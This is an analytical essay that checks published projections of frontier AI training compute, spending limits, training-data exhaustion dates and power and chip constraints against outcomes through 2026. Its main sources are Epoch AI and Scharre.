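The projection was too high on January 1, 2025, and far too low six weeks later. By December, the largest known run was back inside the range. If "2025" means the middle or the end of the year, the published range also misses on that date, by a wide margin. The projection was too low for most of 2025, but a claim that Epoch AI's range failed needs to specify the date.

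The effect of the reversion also changes sign. In January it moved the median slightly closer to the outcome, but from February on it moved the median further away. By December the gradual version had made the forecast about 0.12 worse.

The outcomes are uncertain too. Epoch AI notes in its estimate for Grok 4 that xAI's public statements about training are often vague. It estimates the training compute of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and marks the figure as speculative. Grok-3 would fall inside the February range only if its estimate were about three times too high.

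Epoch AI called its figures "projections, not predictions". They show what past trends imply if naively extended, and the researchers did not expect them to be especially good forecasts. Their main worry was that Moore's law might break down, making the later figures too high. It would be unfair to read the 2025 median as their considered view of that year. But choosing a reversion date and weighting the scenarios required judgments about the future, and this section tests those judgments.

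The year 2030 will be a much better test, because in the most likely scenario the fast growth ends around then. The median for 2030 is 10^28.67, and the range runs from 10^26.71 to 10^29.47. That range is wide enough to include growth from Grok 4 at either 4x a year or a doubling every 20 months.

### A projection with a slowing budget

In March 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, published Scharre's projection, which had the advantage of starting from GPT-4. He assumed that GPT-4 was trained in 2022 with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of $50 million. On the trend, training compute for the largest models doubled every 7.0 months. Chip performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, so training costs doubled more slowly, every 9.7 months.

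Scharre thought a large company could find tens of billions of dollars a year for training if the reward was big enough, and that only governments had ever spent more on one project. If training costs kept growing on trend, they would reach this limit in the late 2020s. Spending growth would probably slow gradually as companies neared the limit, so he lengthened the doubling time of costs by 1.5 months every year. He also assumed that chips would improve more slowly from 2027 and stop improving by 2035, as transistors approached the size of an atom.

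| Year | Unadjusted trend | With limits on cost and hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, $280 million | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, $220 million |
| 2027 | 8.0 × 10^27 FLOP, $3.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, $1.2 billion |
| 2030 | 2.8 × 10^29 FLOP, $50 billion | 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP, $4.3 billion |

In the table, the cut from a mild change to the growth rate grows from about a fifth in 2024 to more than 90% in 2030. Scharre called the 1.5 months arbitrary and, like Epoch AI, said he was not making a prediction.

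For 2025, his rules give 7.4 × 10^26 FLOP on the trend and 4.7 × 10^26 with limits. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, which is close to the adjusted figure. The limit on hardware had not started by then, so the whole adjustment comes from slower growth in budgets.

The success, however, depends on how one counts the time from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Scharre counted whole calendar years from the end of GPT-4's training. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, only 28 months before Grok 4 came out.

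| Months from GPT-4 to Grok 4 | Trend, with log error | With limits, with log error | Forecast value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (calendar years, 2022 to 2025) | 7.4 × 10^26, +0.17 | 4.7 × 10^26, −0.03 | +0.14 |
| 34 | 6.1 × 10^26, +0.09 | 4.0 × 10^26, −0.10 | −0.01 |
| 28 (release to release) | 3.4 × 10^26, −0.17 | 2.5 × 10^26, −0.30 | −0.13 |

Shortening the count by two months removes the whole benefit, and counting from release to release turns it into a loss of about the same size. Training dates are probably the better choice, since companies pay for a run months before they release the model. When Epoch AI compares research budgets with final training runs, it allows for this delay by matching spending to models released a quarter later. But outsiders seldom know exactly when a run ended, so the result for 2025 is best treated as a tie.

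The projection may be more accurate for 2026. It gives 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP with limits and 2.4 × 10^27 without. If Grok 4 were still the largest run, both figures would be too high, and the one with limits would be closer by 0.33 orders of magnitude. An undisclosed run may already have passed either figure.

### How the spending limit moved

The projections were reasonably accurate for single training runs, but the budgets behind Scharre's limit were soon out of date. He used large companies' total spending on research or on capital goods such as buildings and machines. Meta's capital spending was $32 billion in 2022, and the company expected to spend $27 billion to $29 billion in 2023 and $30 billion to $35 billion in 2024. The midpoints of those ranges imply planned growth of about 16% from 2023 to 2024.

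After reporting first-quarter results in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital goods that year, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. That averages about $180 billion per company. Some of the money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and much of the AI hardware will run models for customers rather than train them. Even so, a large company can now find more than "tens of billions" of dollars in a year.

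If the cost of the largest run grows 2.4x a year from Grok 4's $490 million, it will reach a fixed ceiling of $180 billion in about 7 years. If the ceiling keeps growing 77% a year, the cost will take 19 years to reach it. The ceiling is unlikely to grow that fast for 19 years, but a forecast that held it at its 2024 level would have been wrong almost immediately.

Revenue is one reason the limit rose. Scharre warned that his projections did not account for the possibility that income from AI would let companies spend more, and some of the superforecasters had made the same point in 2022. Anthropic shows how large the effect can be. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to almost $40 billion a year now. In August 2026, one unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65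 billion by the end of July. If that is right, sales could more than cover the computing bill, although the company has other costs.

An AI company that sells access to one model can use the income to train the next. A forecaster who compares the cost of future training runs with today's budgets leaves that income out. The old solar forecasts missed a similar feedback.

Companies also used outside funding. By the time Scharre wrote, OpenAI had obtained $10 billion from Microsoft, and Anthropic had obtained $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. The large technology companies at first paid for their data centres mostly from their own profits, but that is changing. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to use savings,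 borrow, or bring in outside investors. Two months later Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic's expansion that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

The third reason is that companies became more willing to pay. Scharre pointed out that many leading developers could already afford larger training runs than they were carrying out. Meta had spent $36 billion on research into the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds, from 2019 to 2022, with no immediate return. GPT-4's final training run cost less than 1% of that. Spending therefore depended on whether companies thought a larger model would be worth more than the other things they could buy. Cotra's 2025 forecast was fairly close partly because she asked what companies would be willing to risk, whereas the superforecasters mostly started from what the last few runs had cost.

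Most of the new money, however, has not gone into the largest training run. Using Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, Poleg reports in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive known run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Over about the same period, Anthropic's annual spending on compute rose about 90-fold. Companies also need chips for experiments and for answering customers' requests.

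OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, between 4 and 38 times the estimated cost of training GPT-4.5. Cotra had assumed a ratio of 2 to 10 for a future project to build transformative AI. A forecast of capital spending can therefore be much too low in the same year that a forecast of the cost of the largest training run is about right, and an analyst who substitutes one for the other will misjudge when money runs out.

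### Why spending must still slow

Carey, Cotra and Epoch AI all argued that spending cannot grow much faster than the economy for ever, and that argument still holds. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. From an annual rate of $40 billion, growth of 4x a year would take Anthropic past 1% of US GDP in about a year and a half and past the whole of US GDP in less than five years, so growth has to slow well before then.

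The big technology companies have less room to increase spending than Anthropic because they already spend more. The $725 billion they plan to spend in 2026 is about 2.4% of US GDP, three times NASA's share at the height of Apollo. If their spending kept growing 77% a year, it would pass 10% of GDP in two and a half years. Companies can borrow to spend more than their cash flow for a while, but they must repay the loans, so in the long run investment can grow only about as fast as the income it produces. Spending could slow well before it reaches any of these limits if AI revenue disappointed investors.

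Epoch AI bases a rough upper limit for the largest training runs on what a national AI project could buy. If the project received the same share of GDP as NASA did at its peak, it would spend $244 billion a year in today's money. Three years of that spending would buy enough hardware for a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, 240 times Grok 4's compute. At the recent growth rate of about 5x a year, the largest run would reach this limit near the end of 2028. If chips keep doubling their performance per dollar every 2.1 years, the limit would rise, and the largest run would reach it in late 2029.

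Three years of that imagined project would cost $732 billion, about what the four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. They will not pool their chips for a single run, so their combined spending does not by itself raise the limit for one run. But it shows how quickly a benchmark such as Apollo can stop being a useful maximum. It also means governments have less spare capacity to take over from companies than Carey assumed in 2018, when he set the government's ceiling at ten times a company's.

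## Limits on training data: exhaustion dates and what followed

A larger training run needs more data as well as more money. Language models learn mostly from text written by people, and training sets grow much faster than people write new text. In 2022 and again in 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated when the largest training set would contain all the usable text. The date they estimated in 2022 has passed.

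### Where the two lines cross

Calculating an exhaustion date requires the stock of usable text, the size of the largest training set and the growth rate of each. Researchers usually count text in tokens, the pieces that a model's software splits it into. One token is about 0.8 of an English word.

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, put the largest language dataset at 2 trillion words in October 2022. Dataset sizes had been doubling every 15.8 months, or growing about 1.7x a year. The researchers estimated that there were 9 trillion words of high-quality text, and that this stock would grow 4% to 5% a year, in line with the world economy. The formula given earlier for a trend meeting a moving ceiling then gives

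ln(9 / 2) / ln(1.69 / 1.045) = 3.1 years

which is late 2025. The paper's own simulation has a median of mid-2024, over a year earlier, so its fitted trend was probably higher than the size of the largest dataset suggests. Its abstract says only that the text would probably run out before 2026.

A second projection started from compute. DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla had found that, for a fixed amount of compute, a model performs best with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so for a training set of D tokens

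compute = 6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

If compute grows 4x a year, a developer following this rule needs only twice as much text each year. The text needed under this projection also exceeds the stock in 2024.

The estimate of the stock was the weak point. The researchers counted the words in digitised books, scientific papers and public code, which came to a few trillion. These sources made up 30% to 50% of the datasets then in use, and filtered web pages made up most of the rest, so the researchers scaled up the count to the size of a complete dataset with the same mix. The web contained far more text than this estimate included, but the method counted only enough of it to keep the same proportions, in effect treating the usual mix of 2022 as a physical limit.

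They also estimated the stock of all text, whatever its quality, at between 69 trillion and 71,000 trillion words. This stock would last until about 2032 on the historical trend or 2040 on the compute projection.

### Why the date moved to 2028

The 2024 version of the paper raised the estimated stock of training data about 30-fold. These figures come from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, the researchers' summary of that paper, with the 2022 figures converted to tokens.

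| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Usable text | Curated sources plus a matching share of web pages | Filtered web text, used more than once |
| Stock | 11 trillion tokens | 300 trillion tokens |
| 90% interval for the stock | 6 to 21 trillion | 100 to 1,000 trillion |
| Median date of exhaustion | Mid-2024 | 2028 |
| Interval for the date | Mid-2023 to late 2025 (90%) | 2026 to 2032 (80%) |

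Two findings from 2023 account for most of the increase. Models trained on carefully filtered web pages could outperform models trained on curated collections, which made the stock about five times larger. Developers could also train on the same text several times with little loss of quality, which multiplied the effective stock by another two to five. Together, these findings increase the effective stock by a factor of 10 to 25, so smaller revisions must explain the rest.

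The two intervals for the stock do not overlap. That looks like the overconfidence common in expert forecasts, although the definition of usable text had also changed. The 2022 paper listed better ways of extracting good text from poor sources among the things that could make its forecast wrong, but its interval was too narrow to allow for an improvement this large.

At the growth rates in the 2022 paper, a 30-fold larger stock of data would have delayed exhaustion by seven years. The median exhaustion date moved by only about four years, partly because training sets were already larger than the old trend implied and were growing faster.

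The new date also depends on how developers divide their compute between model size and training text. Many overtrain, meaning they train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla optimum, because a smaller model costs less to run for customers. Meta's Llama 3 70B was trained on about ten times the optimal number of tokens per parameter. For a given amount of compute, the training set grows with the square root of the overtraining factor, so a factor of 5 takes 2.2 times as much text and brings exhaustion forward by about a year, to 2027. A factor of 100 takes ten times as much text and brings exhaustion forward to 2025.

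Developers can also add parameters while keeping the training set the same size. According to Epoch AI's summary, this could deliver gains equivalent to as much as another hundredfold increase in compute before they level off. Models can therefore still improve once a training run has used all the available text.

### The range for 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI added pictures, video and sound to the calculation, as part of its study of whether compute growth could continue to 2030. It estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by then, enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The top of the token range is 50 times the bottom, but the top of the compute range is more than 3,000 times the bottom, mostly because the formula above squares D.

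The central estimate is that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text, not counting duplicates, which is roughly 30 times the largest training set known in 2024. A model trained on all of it could also have 30 times as many parameters, so training it would take 900 times as much compute, or about 8 × 10^28 FLOP.

Images and video are harder to count than text because nobody knows how much text an image is equivalent to. The internet has perhaps 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI puts each image or second of video at 2 to 290 tokens. Its central guess of 22 adds about 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as all the text. This count also assumes that a model can learn something useful from images in place of text, but little research has examined whether images help a model with language.

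Epoch AI illustrates the top of the range with a calculation that starts from 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video. The total doubles by 2030, filtering removes 80% of it, and developers train on the remainder ten times, which gives 24 quadrillion tokens. Getting this close to the upper limit requires multiplying several uncertain numbers, each near its most generous value.

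A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the study's estimate of what would be feasible by 2030, would need about 800 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule. That is twice the low end of the data range, so by its estimates data could run out before power or chips. The range is too wide to help much in adjusting a forecast, because it allows for both a data shortage before 2030 and ample data for years afterwards.

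### Training sets since 2024

Developers publish few details about their data, and the best recent figures come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its V3 model, from December 2024, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Kili Technology. *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence*, DeepSeek's June 2026 paper on V4, reported more than 32 trillion. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for the larger version, V4-Pro. That is growth of about 1.7x a year, slower than the 2.7x Epoch AI estimated for leading language models in 2025.

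V4 makes it possible to roughly score the 2022 forecast. The first trend in the table starts from the largest dataset in October 2022. The second trend passes through the paper's median exhaustion date. The capped forecast keeps training sets at the size of the estimated data stock.

| Forecast for June 2026 | Tokens | Log error against 33 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Trend from the largest dataset of 2022 | 17 trillion | −0.28 |
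| Trend through the mid-2024 crossing | 34 trillion | +0.02 |
| Capped at the 2022 stock | 13 trillion | −0.40 |

The capped forecast was less accurate than either trend forecast, with a forecast value added of −0.12 or −0.38, depending on the trend. A larger, undisclosed dataset would not change this, because the capped forecast is the lowest of the three.

The 2022 paper counted each piece of text once, whereas DeepSeek's figure may include repeats and text written by other models. Both trends were closer than the cap to the actual amount if V4-Pro's training set contained more than 21 trillion tokens of distinct human text, and the cap was closer than both if it contained fewer than 15 trillion. DeepSeek is vague about what the corpus contains, according to The Decoder, but says it added more text in several languages. The 2022 estimate of the stock covered only English, so some of the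 growth came from text that the original limit left out.

It is too early to score the 2024 version. V4-Pro's training set is only about a tenth of the estimated stock. If the largest training sets start from there and grow 2.7x a year, they will be as large as the stock around the end of 2028. At DeepSeek's slower growth rate, this will happen in 2031. Both dates are within the published interval.

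V4-Pro also shows why a data limit is hard to express as an amount of compute. It is a sparse model that uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. By the usual formula, its pre-training took about 10^25 FLOP, half as much as GPT-4's. Under the Chinchilla rule, the optimal amount of data for that much compute is less than 6 trillion tokens, but V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion.

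A model with the same proportions would use up 300 trillion tokens at about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, less than twice the compute of Grok 4. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI noted that sparse models might exhaust the data much sooner, but it left them out because researchers understand their scaling poorly. If text became scarce, developers could use more parameters per token, but the model would cost more to run.

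### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

None of these stocks includes synthetic data, meaning training material that an AI model produces. The 2022 paper said that such data could make the supply practically infinite, but that its usefulness and affordability were uncertain.

Synthetic data works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. A model can write a hundred versions of a program, and software can run tests on each and keep the ones that pass. The next model trains on those versions. Essays and business plans have no such test, so developers may use another model to judge them, and that model's mistakes get into the training data.

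Reinforcement learning uses the same advantage more directly. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. People have to supply problems with checkable answers, but they don't have to write the reasoning. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 model generated trillions of tokens in its reasoning training from tens of millions of tokens of human-written data. At that ratio, the supply of human text hardly limits this part of training.

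Training on synthetic data mainly requires extra compute. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI considered a developer who wants to train a model with ten times the compute of an existing one, using only text that the older model generates. If the old model has N parameters, the new one has about 3.2N, and training it takes 6 × 3.2N, or 19N FLOP per token. The old model normally takes 2N FLOP to generate a token. Reasoning step by step raises the quality to roughly that of a model with ten times the compute, but increases this to 20N. Generating the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on it, so the developer needs twice the compute in total. With compute growing 4x a year, that doubling equals six months of growth.

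That estimate was speculative, and nobody had yet shown that the method worked for the main training of a leading model. Models can also get worse when they learn too much from other models' output, which researchers call model collapse. Some abilities may be beyond what the older model can produce, and generating more text would not help with those. Epoch AI's 2025 report still described it as uncertain how widely the benefits would extend beyond subjects such as mathematics and programming.

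The amount of generated text is unlikely to be the problem. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year, which is more than V4-Pro's training set, though most of the generated text was presumably unsuitable for training.

DeepSeek also still relies on human text. Its V4 model card lists public internet data and licensed data as the two main sources for pre-training, and The Decoder reports that the company filtered mass-produced, automatically generated content out of its web data. So far, synthetic data has mostly supplemented human text, especially after pre-training.

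### Claims that pre-training had reached its limit

Known training sets do not support Elon Musk's claim in January 2025, reported by SAP, that AI training had exhausted the sum of human knowledge in 2024. DeepSeek had just trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, when even the low estimate of the stock of training data was 100 trillion, and it later more than doubled its training set.

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o about as much as its extra compute should have allowed. It still disappointed many users, and became the usual example for people who argued that pre-training no longer produced worthwhile gains, regardless of how much text was left. According to Epoch AI, it scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and 26% higher on hard mathematics problems. Gains on these tests had recently averaged 14% and 19% for each tenfold increase in compute. Shifting money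 to post-training, which had already made GPT-5 cheaper to train, would have made sense even with unlimited text.

### A shortage of text and a slowdown in AI

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) treated running out of text and a slowdown in AI progress as separate questions, though a forecast of the first is often taken as a forecast of the second. They were almost sure that high-quality text would run out within about four years, but in *Will we run out of ML data?*, a post accompanying the first paper, they put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20%.

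In 2024 the researchers expected work on synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning to succeed, because companies would spend more on it as text got scarcer. Their comments to the press sounded gloomier. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2024) that there was a serious bottleneck and that companies that reached it could no longer scale up their models efficiently. Many articles, including SAP's, gave 2026 as the year text could run out, which was the early end of a range that extended to 2032.

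The 20% forecast remains open until 2040, and even then a single outcome can't show whether 20% was the right probability. Published estimates of training compute show no clear sign of the slowdown so far. The 2030 range will be even harder to test because it is an estimate of what is feasible, so a smaller training run would not refute it.

Some forecasters did lower their forecasts because of limits on data. The superforecasters whose 2022 forecast of training costs proved far too low gave a shortage of text as one of several reasons, so that concern explains only part of their error.

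Suppose text does run out in 2028, developers replace it with synthetic data, and compute stays on trend. Lowering a compute forecast because of the shortage would have made it less accurate, even if the shortage was real and compute would have grown faster without it. The forecaster also needed to predict whether developers would find a substitute. Similarly, Hoeneisen and Mead's limit on transistors applied to a design that manufacturers later abandoned.

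The substitute has the opposite effect on a forecast of how much human text developers will use. If they switch to synthetic data, their use of human text levels off as predicted, and the adjustment should be counted as fully correct even if AI progress continues at the same pace.

The 2022 forecast does not really fit either case, because developers never had to work around the shortage it predicted. Filtering and repetition made much more text usable before the limit took effect. This suggests that the forecast underestimated the stock of usable text, but we can learn little from it about how companies would cope with a real shortage.

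If a real shortage of human text comes, the size of the adjustment should depend on how much extra compute the substitute requires. Epoch AI roughly estimates that replacing human text with generated data would double the compute needed for a given model, so a forecast of what models can do should shift about six months later. A forecast of compute itself might need no reduction, provided it counts the compute used to generate the data.

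## Limits on power and chips: Epoch AI's 2024 study of growth to 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about 4x a year until 2030. It considered four limits: electric power, chip production, text, and the latency wall, which limits how much training fits into a given time however many chips a developer has. The largest runs then used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and six more years of 4x growth would bring that to 2 × 10^29. Epoch AI concluded that runs of that size would probably be possible, so it did not adjust the trend.

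A forecaster who considers the limits and leaves the forecast unchanged has made a judgment that could be wrong. Even the largest training run of 2030 may not show whether it was, because the study estimates only what is feasible. But its estimates depend on assumptions about how fast data centres and chip production would expand, and we can compare those assumptions with more than two years of actual growth.

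### Converting power and chips into compute

A supply of chips sets a ceiling on training compute:

largest run = chips × operations per second per chip × share of top speed × length of run

Epoch AI's reference case was Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. Meta trained it for 72 days on 16,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at top speed the cluster would have done 10^26 FLOP in that time. The training run actually used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 40% of the maximum.

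A limit on power has to be converted into a number of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but servers, networking and cooling bring the total to 1,700 watts per chip. Dividing the available power by this total gives the number of chips a site can run. At that rate, Meta's 16,000 chips needed 27 megawatts (MW). Later chips do more work per watt, so Epoch AI also projected efficiency to 2030.

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
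|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Latency wall | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power that one H100 provides, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The ranges come from simulations that draw each uncertain input at random. Epoch AI linked some of the draws. For example, simulated futures with fast growth in chip production tend to have fast growth in power too, since large investments in one would probably come with large investments in the other.

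The campus range starts near the 960 MW that Amazon had arranged to buy from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It ends at 5 GW, the size of a campus that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly considering. Epoch AI doubted that any one place could supply more than 10 GW, because it expected all the data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the US, to need roughly that much by 2030.

Developers can get more power by training one model at several sites, as Google reportedly did with Gemini Ultra. Each site works on its share of a batch of training data, and the sites then exchange their results. The distance between sites matters little. An exchange over an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre connecting US data centres takes signals about 0.11 seconds, so a 300-day run has time for 240 million exchanges. The amount of data is a bigger problem. Sending the updates for a model with 16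 trillion parameters through a single switch, even the best current one, takes about 5 seconds, which would limit the run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI expected developers to use many switches side by side, and faster ones by 2030, which would allow 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

The latency wall applies even to a single site with unlimited chips. A model processes each batch one layer at a time, and each layer needs a minimum time to compute and pass on its results. Larger models have more layers and need more data. Developers can put more data into each batch, but beyond a certain size, larger batches add little to what the model learns.

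In one calculation, Epoch AI put the limit at a model with 700 trillion parameters. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter, in batches of 60 million tokens, takes about 230 million batches. A nine-month run leaves a tenth of a second per batch, enough for about 840 layers at 120 microseconds each. The run would use about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Slower connections between servers lower this limit and larger batches raise it, so Epoch AI gave a wide range.

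### The 6 GW estimate

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large as Llama 3.1 405B, but Epoch AI did not expect it to need 5,000 times the power. It expected chips to become 4 times as efficient by 2030. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double the work done per watt, and runs would last 3 times as long, which spreads the same work over more days. Together these savings come to a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24, so

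5,000 / 24 = 208

208 × 27 MW = 5.6 GW

which Epoch AI rounds to 6 GW. The whole US had about 1,200 GW of generating capacity, but few industrial sites drew more than about 1 GW.

The result depends heavily on the three savings. The table shows how much power the run would need if one of them did not happen.

| Assumption | Power needed |
|---|---|
| All three savings | 5.6 GW |
| Training stays at 16 bits | 11.3 GW |
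| Runs still last 72 days | 16.9 GW |
| Chips become no more efficient | 22.5 GW |

The longer runs are the least certain of the three, because developers may not choose them. A run three times as long as Llama's takes seven months, and its methods may be out of date by the time it ends.

In 2025 Epoch AI reconsidered this assumption with the Electric Power Research Institute, a US non-profit that does research for the electricity industry. Training runs had been getting 26% to 50% longer each year, and the two organisations expected this growth to slow to between 10% and 20%. If runs lengthen by 10% a year, the estimate of 5.6 GW becomes 9.5 GW. The organisations themselves forecast that the power for the largest run would grow 2.2x to 2.9x a year and reach 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

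That range is a forecast of demand, made without modeling in detail whether anyone could supply that much power. Epoch AI said the upper end might not be feasible. By the 2024 estimates, 16 GW is more than any single campus could provide but well within the range for several sites. Developers unwilling to train for longer might also accept smaller runs instead of building larger clusters. Compute would then grow more slowly and need less power.

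### Why power was expected to run short first

The midpoint of the range for power across several sites, on a logarithmic scale, is 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the same value the trend reaches in 2030. The median for chips is 9 × 10^29 FLOP, which the trend would reach about a year later. The low end of the latency range is 15 times the trend's value for 2030. The range for data is too wide to rank data among the limits.

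The estimate for a training run spread across several sites starts from about 40 GW of US data-centre capacity in 2024, which grows to 90 GW by 2030 at 15% a year. Ordinary computing, such as websites and cloud storage, used about 37 GW and would need about 60 GW at 8% growth a year, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the company with the most capacity would have a third of this and could put 80% of its share, or 8 GW, into one training run.

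Because AI gets the power that ordinary computing leaves over, small changes in the overall growth rate have a large effect. Growth of 10% a year leaves only 11 GW for AI, while 20% leaves nearly 60 GW. The assumption that the largest training run gets 80% of its company's power also looks generous. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that AI companies divided their power about equally between training, experiments and serving customers. With a third of its company's power, the largest run would get 3.3 GW, well short of the 5.6 GW it needs.

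Power also ranked first partly because Epoch AI cautiously limited its estimate of supply to what utilities and independent analysts were forecasting, although it thought developers could afford much more. Building and running a gas plant with carbon capture to power an H100 would add about $6,000, or 20%, to the chip's $30,000 price. By 2030 a dollar's worth of chips would draw twice as much power, which would raise the extra cost to 40%. Companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay this extra cost too.

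The US had also built quickly before, adding a net 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010. Builders could finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, but new plants waited five years on average for permission to join the grid. Transmission lines took about ten years, and transformers took up to two years to arrive. Epoch AI therefore named power as the limit that developers would probably reach first, but thought it might be easier to relax than the limit on chips.

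### How packaging and memory limit chip output

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, mounts the processor and memory side by side in a process called advanced packaging. Processors were not scarce in 2024. Two million H100s, about a year's shipments, would use about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the relevant production line.

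Packaging was scarcer because new facilities need complex equipment from many suppliers and specially trained staff. TSMC planned to increase its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 a month at the end of 2024, and then by 60% a year through 2026. Memory makers had already sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they would produce until 2026. They were expected to produce two to three times as much in 2024 as in 2023, but much of the increase came from converting production lines that had been making ordinary memory, which they can do only once per line. One analyst firm expected high-bandwidth memory output to grow 45% a year until 2028.

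From these figures, Epoch AI projected that AI chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. It expected each year's chips to be 44% faster than the previous year's. Multiplying the two growth rates means the total computing power of the chips made each year would grow 1.9x to 2.9x annually.

Even the upper rate is below 4x. Training compute can grow faster than chip output only if the largest run uses a bigger share of the world's chips, lasts longer or makes better use of each chip. The share had plenty of room to grow in 2024, because no single run used more than a small part of the world's chips. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If a developer could get at most a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million.

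### Data centres in late 2026

In November 2026 the largest AI data center by power was the site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its IT power, which covers computing hardware but not cooling, at 1,037 MW. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to about 1.2 GW, so this campus had already passed the low end of the 2024 study's range for 2030.

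Power needs have grown faster since the study than before it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the power needs of leading systems doubled every year. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3x a year. The record needs to grow only about 1.5x a year to reach 5.6 GW by the end of 2030, and construction plans are roughly in line with that rate. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW in total.

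But projects have finished later than planned. In 2025 Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW of total power during 2026. The last column shows the November estimates with Epoch AI's usual allowances for overheads applied.

| Site | Expected to pass 1 GW | Total power in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January | 1.2 GW |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February | 1.3 GW |
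| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March, borderline | just under 1 GW at most |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May | just under 1 GW at most |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July | 1.0 to 1.2 GW |

Three of the five had probably done so by November. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power can easily be off by a factor of 1.4, so the other two may have as well. New Carlisle seems to have been about two months late. Colossus 2 had only half its planned chips in April, so it was probably at least five months late. Delays of this size matter little for 2030, but they would make a forecast for a particular year somewhat less accurate.

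Epoch AI's estimate of power for AI across the US looks too low. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that Epoch AI relied on, counted 3 GW at North American AI data centres at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's central estimate is that this grows 47% a year, which gives about 8 GW by July 2026. By then AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US. If the world total was only 20 GW, the US share would be about 14 GW. The two counts cover slightly different things, but a gap this large suggests that the utilities' forecasts were a poor guide to how fast AI could get power. The IEA's solar projections went wrong in a similar way.

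Slow grid connections have not stopped these sites either. The largest have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, compared with a five-year wait for new power plants and ten years for transmission lines. The first gigawatt sites must have used spare capacity on the existing grid, or generators that did not have to wait for a grid connection. Spare capacity is limited, so power may be harder to get for later sites. Epoch AI doubted in 2024 that any planned US power station could support an on-site data centre of more than 3 GW by 2030, and the largest planned site is still slightly below that size.

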